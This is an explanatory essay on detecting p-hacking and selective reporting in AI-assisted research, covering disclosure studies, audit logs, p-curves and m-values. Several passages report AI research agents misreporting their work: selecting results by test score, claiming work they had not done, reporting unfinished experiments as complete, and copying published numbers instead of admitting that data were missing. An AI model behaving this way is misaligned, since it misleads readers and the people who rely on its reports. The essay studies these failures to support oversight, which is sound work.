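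Few authors disclose AI use, even when journals require it. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues studied 25,114 manuscripts submitted to BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, when disclosure was mandatory, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Of these, 1,431 (5.7%) disclosed any AI use, mostly to improve the writing. Only 44, or about one in 570, mentioned using AI to collect or analyse data, and 15 mentioned using it to write code. In surveys, 28% to 76% of researchers have said they use AI, according to EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because researchers who use AI may not use it on every manuscript, and coding agents were much less common in 2024.

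Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers in that period showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

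Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195, of which six had disclosed AI use. Such detectors make mistakes. Before AI writing tools became popular, this one flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles. It also did not flag nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use, although some of these may have contained little AI text.

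Computer scientists disclose AI use more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR conference and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. But 95 unrelated ICLR submissions contained the same statement word for word, so a high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that readers learn much.

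Even a fully and truthfully disclosed prompt may reveal little, because someone with a stake in the outcome can rerun a neutral prompt until they get the result they want.

### What auditors find in logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit models to the training data, choose between them using the validation data, and use the test data once, for the final score. Choosing a model because of its test score is a form of p-hacking.

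The team invented a task that neither system could have seen before, which was to work out a hidden rule governing strings of coloured shapes. They then looked for four kinds of failure:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.
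- **Leaking test data into training.** Neither system did this, but both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without disclosing it in the paper.
- **Misusing metrics.** Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked whichever score looked better, although the order in which the instructions listed the scores affected the choice.
- **Selecting results afterwards.** Both systems did this.

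To test whether the systems selected experiments by their test scores, the team took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 selected the worst candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Nobody had asked either system to find a flattering result, but the component that scored the candidates had access to the test results and favoured high ones.

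Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these failures. For each failure, the model audited 200 projects, half of which contained the failure. The team had to insert some of the rarer failures by hand.

| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Failures caught, paper alone | Failures caught, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
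| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught more than twice the share of selected results, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the projects that had no selected results. If one paper in ten contained selected results, an auditor with these error rates would flag 310 of every 1,000 papers, and only 67 of those flags would be correct. A newer model might do better, but a flag should lead to closer review rather than rejection.

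Newer research agents also produce papers that don't match their records. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open problems that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The agents had to submit code and logs with each paper. GPT-6 Astra checked all 135 submissions against a list of integrity requirements and found that 114 failed at least one requirement.

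Most of these failures were not p-hacking. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in the files, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. In 23, the agent used data reserved for the final test while developing its method, which is closer to selective reporting.

The failure rate also depended on the agent and the judge. GPT-6 Astra, which judged all the papers, including its own, failed on four of 15, while six other agents failed on all 15. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second judge based on another company's model re-examined 30 submissions and passed twice as many as the first.

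Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers. In a sample of 18 submissions, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only searches the files for a reported number would accept at least 87% of these errors. The team built a checker that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right run. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others were traceable too, so a failed check is poor evidence of misconduct.

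In an experiment called InnovationEval, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Someone reading only the papers could easily have missed it.

However, agents do not keep reliable records. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, for example because they lacked a dated plan or a list of attempted work. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then checked its work against the schedule instead of the plan and reported that all 41 runs were complete. Software that automatically records every command would be safer than relying on an agent's account.

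### A clean log after a private search

Even an automatic log covers only the sessions in which someone switches it on. The coffee company could run its 100 specifications on its own computers, pick the best, and then open a new logged session and ask for only that analysis. The log it submitted would be accurate but show only one analysis. A law firm can use a consulting expert in the same way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that isn't logged.

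A few hidden searches can make clean logs much less informative. If one in ten studies with a clean log followed a hidden search that was certain to produce a significant result, a significant result would multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by 5.7, compared with 16 for a single planned test.

### Logs kept by the data holder

A data holder can close this gap by letting researchers analyse the data only through its system. Researchers and software developers at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY, which works this way for general practice health records in England. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them, and NHS England approves each project.

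Researchers write their code on dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but describe no real patients. They then submit the code to OpenSAFELY, which runs it on the real records. The researchers see only summary results such as tables and graphs. Before any of these leave the secure system, at least two trained people check that they don't reveal information about individuals.

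Searching the dummy data wouldn't help an interested party, because the data don't show which specification gives the wanted result on real patients. The party would have to run each specification on the real records, and OpenSAFELY publicly logs every such run. It publishes the code when the researchers share their results or, if they abandon the project, within 12 months of the first run on real records. A researcher therefore can't try 100 specifications, report one and keep the rest secret indefinitely.

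OpenSAFELY's *Event log* lists the project, the user, the time and whether the run succeeded or failed. Someone has to read the code to count the specifications, because one request can contain many jobs and a job may prepare data instead of testing a hypothesis. One request from a University of Bristol project in September 2025 contained 896 jobs.

A party could also spread its search over several projects. It could publish a favourable result from one while the code from an unfinished project was still private, although the public log would show that both projects existed. OpenSAFELY's designers wanted to protect patients and earn public trust, so its value against p-hacking is inferred from its design rather than measured.

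Like releasing data only to researchers who have filed a plan, this method can't help with data already in circulation or with trials whose data the company itself holds. It also needs lasting institutional support. As of January 2026, researchers could not use the records held by Optum, one of OpenSAFELY's two main data suppliers, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

### Signed and attested logs

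AI companies could make logs harder to alter by signing them. For each entry *e*ᵢ, software calculates a short code called a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Changing or deleting an entry changes every hash after it. At the end of the session, the AI company signs the last hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The coffee company could no longer delete 99 specifications from a session and pass off the rest as the full log.

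A signature proves that nobody has altered a log, but the log could still leave out whole sessions. The AI company might count all of a customer's sessions on the same file, but the customer could use a second account, a rival's agent or an open model on its own computers.

Attested logs come from secure hardware that certifies which code ran on which data. If the data holder encrypts the data and only that hardware has the key, every analysis must run on it, and the hardware can report how many were run. A company could then prove that it ran only one analysis without publishing its data or code. This works only if nobody saw the data before encryption, so a company running its own trial would have to encrypt the records as it collected them.

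### Privacy, secrecy and the burden on reviewers

Publishing logs can harm people who took part in a study. An agent's log may include lines from medical records or interviews that the agent printed while checking the data. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem because researchers write code without seeing real records, so the code contains no patient information. Other researchers would have to remove private details before publishing their logs, and a dishonest one could use this as an excuse to remove unwelcome results.

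Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy, since prompts and analyses can reveal product plans. They could show the full log in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor and publish only the number of analyses and the range of results, though readers would then have to trust whoever checked the log.

Storing the records is feasible even for large projects. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Reading such records is harder, since one agent in the study by Lee and colleagues, Kimi K3, produced logs with a median of 4,409 steps per paper. Few volunteer reviewers could read that much, so journals would need AI auditors, and people to check whether the problems they flag are real.

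Disclosure can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputation, although their study did not ask authors why. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

Analysis logs could create the same problem. Suppose two teams each run 20 specifications and find the same result. One submits a log of all 20, while the other submits a log of only its final run. An editor who applies the Bonferroni correction may reject the first paper and accept the second, which gives both teams a reason to hide their other runs in future. Editors can reduce this penalty by treating a long log as information about the strength of the evidence, not as a sign of misconduct. A log kept by the data holder is fairer still, because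 it records all 20 analyses for both teams.

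## Checking a result against the analyses that could have been run

An analysis log misses any search run before logging began. But readers can test a result without the author's help. They can look for signs of selection in the p-values of a group of papers, or reanalyse the data to see what results other specifications would have given.

### What a group of p-values can reveal

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) proposed plotting the distribution of the significant p-values from a set of studies. If no effect exists and every study runs one planned test, a fifth of the significant p-values will fall below 0.01 and a fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. Real effects produce more very small p-values, which skews the curve to the right. Researchers who adjust an analysis until a p-value of 0.06 drops just below 0.05 add values at the upper end of the curve, which can skew it to the left.

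Tests for bunching, such as the one by Head and colleagues, look for the same excess in a narrower band.

Both methods work best when researchers stop as soon as they reach significance. An AI agent can easily keep running analyses and report the smallest p-value it finds. The table shows how this changes the significant results, assuming independent tests.

| How each study got its result | p below 0.01 | p between 0.04 and 0.05 |
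|---|---|---|
| Real effect, one test with 80% power | 74% | 3% |
| No effect, one test | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, smallest p-value from 10 tests | 24% | 16% |
| No effect, smallest p-value from 100 tests | 64% | 1% |

The last row looks much like a real effect, and a test for bunching would find nothing. Specifications run on one dataset are usually correlated, so the smallest of 100 p-values may be distributed more like the smallest of ten independent ones. An agent that can choose among many unrelated outcomes could produce results closer to the last row.

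Simonsohn and colleagues call this ambitious p-hacking, and they acknowledge on their blog, Data Colada, that it can give p-curve a false right skew. *Better P-Curves* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes their more robust test, which also examines the p-values below 0.025 separately. This helps when researchers go only a little past the threshold. But if each researcher ran 100 independent tests of nonexistent effects and reported only the smallest p-value, 69% of the reported values below 0.025 would also be below 0.01, compared with 40% if each ran a single test, so that part of the curve would be skewed too.

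Statisticians also disagree about p-curve's general reliability. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) argue in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* that its tests lack the properties users ascribe to them. Data Colada replied that the criticisms rely on extreme cases and don't address how often p-curve misleads people in practice. One such case combines six p-values below 1 in 750 trillion with a seventh of 0.0499997.

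Even a reliable p-curve could not show whether a particular paper was p-hacked. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) explains that right skew suggests only that at least some of the studies found real effects.

### Running the alternative analyses

A checker who has the data can test a single paper with multiverse analysis, which means running all or many defensible specifications and reporting the whole distribution of results.

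Suppose a coffee company reports that coffee drinkers have better memories. A checker could run the analysis with every combination of three memory tests, two measures of coffee drinking, four age ranges and eight sets of control variables, for a total of 192 specifications. If nearly all of them show a similar benefit, the finding doesn't depend on the company's choices. If the estimates are scattered around zero and the company's is among the highest, readers have reason to suspect that the company picked its specification for the result.

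A specification curve plots these results from the lowest estimate to the highest. Marks below each estimate show the analysis choices that produced it, so a reader might notice that every large benefit comes from the same memory test.

Before AI agents, researchers had to list the alternatives by hand, which was laborious and limited the curve to what they could think of. Miao and colleagues instead collected the specifications that their agents tried on the immigration question. They ran 20 agents with each of three personas: the two opposing ones from their steering experiment and a neutral one. At 100 specifications per agent, this produced about 6,000. Other agents criticised and revised these and rejected those with major errors, leaving 4,392.

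Most of these analyses gave a negative estimate. In the median estimate, support for welfare programmes fell by 0.17 percentage points when immigrants' share of the population rose by one point. The sign depended heavily on the analyst's choices. A statistical model could correctly classify a pair of specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, about 92% of the time from their descriptions.

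### The m-value

The m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. If *z*₀ is the reported *z*-statistic, then

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with *z* ≤ *z*₀, share of analyses with *z* ≥ *z*₀)

The formula doubles the smaller of the two shares, as in the calculation of a standard two-sided p-value. A p-value describes how much results would vary if researchers repeated one analysis on new data, while an m-value describes how much they vary when different analysts use the same data. Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with AI agents, using a method they call Agentic Bootstrap.

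If research teams picked their analyses at random from the collection, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% would fall below 0.05. For the immigration question, the middle 95% of *z*-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and any result outside that range has an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. Of these results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, the share with an m-value below 0.05 was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

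Some human results may be extreme for other reasons, such as errors or differences in method. The survey covers about 152,000 people but only about 107 combinations of country and year, and the immigration figures are the same for everyone in a combination. An analyst who treats all those people as independent evidence will get a *z*-statistic that is much too large. The agents' analyses went through a review that could catch this mistake, while the human results appear to have entered the comparison as reported. About a fifth of the human specifications also used types of model that the agents never tried.

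### Judging one extreme result

One anti-immigration team reported an estimate of −0.35 with a *z*-statistic of −12.2. The p-value is below 10⁻³³, so chance in who was sampled is not a plausible explanation if the team's standard error is right. The m-value is 0.03. Halving it gives the share of analyses with a *z*-statistic of −12.2 or lower, which is 1.5%, or about 66 of the 4,392. (Miao and colleagues describe this as about 3% of analyses, which is the doubled figure.)

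They classify a result with a small p-value and a large m-value as a robust signal, and a result with small values for both as analysis-fragile. This result is analysis-fragile. Most analyses also found less support for welfare where immigration was higher, but the apparent certainty of this result is unusual. Readers should not treat it as overwhelming evidence unless the team can justify the choices that set it apart.

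The size of the estimate is another warning sign. On the scale used for the other results, −0.35 means a one-point rise in immigrants' share cuts support by 35 percentage points, about 200 times the median estimate. A three-point rise would eliminate support. The team may have used a different unit or made an error, and the m-value can't distinguish either from deliberate selection.

A moderately extreme result can also pass the test when it shouldn't. A pro-immigration campaign could report a specification with a *z*-statistic of 2.5. Its p-value would be about 0.01 and its m-value above 0.05, because 2.5 is within the middle 95% of the results. Under a simple rule based on those thresholds, the result would count as robust, although 71% of the analyses give results in the opposite direction. Readers therefore need to see the whole distribution as well as the m-value.

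### Whether AI analysts represent human ones

An m-value is only as reliable as the collection of analyses used to compute it. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with Codex and GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Code. For 93% of the human results, the m-value was on the same side of 0.05 with both collections, so the choice of model made little difference in that case.

AI models can differ from one another much more when nobody tells them to vary their methods. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents tested six hypotheses, including whether the market had become more efficient. To measure efficiency, 87% of the agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one standard statistic, autocorrelation, while all those using Claude Opus 4.6 chose another, the variance ratio.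 A collection of analyses from Opus alone would have included none based on autocorrelation.

When asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 5%. Both answers can be correct because the fund's price roughly doubled. The agents disagreed because the question was vague, and an m-value would be misleading here because the two answers are not rival estimates of the same thing.

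Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with 164 human finance teams. Both groups tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock futures. The two sets of estimates differed significantly on five hypotheses. The middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range for the AI than for the humans on five of the six. GPT-5.2 used fewer types of model and rarely removed outliers.

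This narrowness could make ordinary human work look suspicious. For one hypothesis, about the share of trading done on behalf of clients, the median human estimate was a fall of 3.3% a year. At least 90% of the AI runs found a steeper fall, so the typical human team would have had an m-value below 0.2. At least a tenth of the human estimates were higher than every AI estimate and would have had an m-value of zero. The agents that Miao and colleagues used should try a wider range of analyses because they had instructions to vary seven kinds of choices.

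### Common errors and unusual good analyses

Even a broad collection of analyses can consist mostly of bad ones. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents choose valid statistical tests, using a benchmark of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Some tasks contain deliberate traps, such as outliers. Two members of the team also helped develop the m-value.

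One task is to determine whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and those points produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

If most agents make the same mistake, the correct analysis could have the small m-value. The reviewers in the immigration study might not notice, because they saw a summary of each specification's variables, sample and model, but no plot of the data. The Fisher-R1 team trained a new model on simulated datasets for which they knew the right test. It succeeded on its first attempt 21% more often, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong Chinese model. Better agents should make the m-value more reliable, but the benchmark accepts only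 one reference answer for each task, while real questions often have several defensible ones.

An unusual analysis can also be better than the usual ones. For example, the analysis that adjusted for diet quality and access to food found no link between vitamin D and depression, but it would look like an outlier if few agents thought to make that adjustment. Conversely, if every specification leaves out smoking, coffee may look harmful in all of them, and the company's critics could report that result with an m-value large enough to reassure readers.

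In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman objects more fundamentally to counting specifications. She asked Claude Code to run a multiverse analysis of one of her studies, and it summarised the results by how often they were significant. She argues that this frequency has no clear meaning because specifications are not random draws from a population. Adding 50 near-copies of one regression, for example, would change the frequency without adding any evidence.

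Miao and colleagues partly answer this by defining the m-value relative to a stated way of generating analyses. The m-value then measures how unusual a result is among the analyses the AI agents produce. Whether the agents' choices deserve equal weight is still a matter of judgement.

### Building a favourable multiverse

An interested party could exploit this by building its own collection of analyses. Suppose 2% of the analyses by neutral agents show a benefit from coffee at least as large as the company's result, which gives that result an m-value of 0.04. The company then adds an equal number of analyses by agents biased towards finding coffee healthy, and 10% of these show such a benefit. The combined share is 6%, so the m-value rises to 0.12.

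Someone who wanted to discredit an honest result could make the collection of analyses narrower instead. In the experiment by Gao and Xiao, each agent first revised its work in response to written reviews from other AI models. Many agents changed their methods, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. Each agent then read the five highest-rated reports and could revise again. In the groups that converged, the spread fell 80% to 99% from its original level.

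Much of this convergence was imitation. Four of the five top reports used the same measure of how trades affect prices, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to it. The top reports disagreed on whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares, and 78 agents switched from dollars to shares while 41 switched the other way. The overall spread grew for two of the six hypotheses because agents adopted the new methods inconsistently. Whoever chooses the example papers could therefore make agents agree on a method without showing that it is the right one.

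A published recipe for the agents, fixed before anyone sees the result, would prevent most of this tampering. But the company could run the recipe itself and look for a specification that is favourable, significant and not too unusual. It could also switch to another dataset, since an m-value covers only the analyses of a single dataset. The check would still limit how extreme a claim the company could make from the data it chose.

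### Rerunning published work

Before looking at alternatives, a checker can test whether the reported result follows from the author's data and code. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents 221 tasks based on 54 published papers. A typical task was to run the code and report a coefficient. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly, compared with 62.1% for Codex with GPT-5.3. The benchmark consists almost entirely of results that people had already reproduced exactly, so these figures don't show how much social science is reproducible.

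For ten tasks, the data needed were missing, and the correct response was to say so. The table shows how often the agents did this, averaged over three runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with a request to match the published results | 70% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy numbers from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate them. Asking Codex to match the published results made it worse at spotting the problem. Claude Code got worse just from having the paper. Ten tasks are too few for precise comparisons, but the results suggest that a checking agent shouldn't see the answer it is supposed to verify.

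In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave AI agents the original data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, but not the code or results, and had them write their own analyses. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, and more than 70% fell within its 95% confidence interval. Most discrepancies arose from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. Rerunning an author's code repeats any choices the author left out of the paper, whereas this kind of check can reveal them.

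Checking also involves finding mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for errors and suggest two robustness checks. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT without reading the paper or code themselves.

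| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Suggested two good checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 88% |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 86% |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 63% |

The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so its AI-led results are weak evidence about current agents. Claude Code's 93.4% suggests that agents have become far better at running other people's code, although the tasks were different and that benchmark did not test whether agents notice mistakes in the code. In the experiment, AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, which suggests that people may check less carefully when they have AI help.

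### The cost of checking and who might pay

Checking has become much cheaper, but it still costs more than searching. An agent can run 100 specifications for $1.68, while the 60 agent sessions in the immigration collection cost about $100, which seems to leave out the AI reviews. Human work costs far more. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on their whole experiment. The organisers of the project with 164 human teams estimated that it took about 27 person-years, which Gao and Xiao value at about $2.7 million.

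One collection of analyses can serve every paper on the same question and dataset. This helps with a popular question such as immigration and welfare, but less with papers that each pair a new predictor with a new disease. Checking the 341 NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found would cost about $34,000, at $100 per paper. People would then have to examine the results that looked unusual, and about 17 of the papers would have an m-value below 0.05 even if every author had chosen a defensible analysis at random.

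Journals are the most obvious candidates to pay for AI checks. Brodeur and colleagues cite estimates of about $365 for reproducing a study in leading economics journals and $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. An AI check could fit within such budgets, but a journal that doesn't already pay for checks has little financial reason to start, since most of the benefit goes to readers. Regulators have a stronger reason to pay when an expensive rule depends on a few studies.

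Opponents of a finding would often willingly pay to check it against other analyses, but they might search for one that makes the finding disappear. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want publishers to require runnable analyses and encourage reviewers to have agents try to break each paper's main claim. In their own demonstration, they told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in NHANES data and another to find none. Both succeeded with defensible choices, which suggests that a reviewer's agent could also break a sound claim.

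The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second found almost no difference (p = 0.86). But the second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same units, ran from −0.050 to 0.060, which included the first agent's estimate. An opponent could present the second analysis as a refutation, although it was just too imprecise to confirm the link. A fair check would have to report every attempt to refute the claim, including those that failed.

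Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than money. Outsiders can't reanalyse a company's private trial unless the company releases the records or a regulator demands them. If the data holder is willing to help, the AI model does not need access to the data. Huang and colleagues could not share their confidential trading records with OpenAI, so they gave GPT-5.2 only a description of the dataset and ran its code on their own computers.
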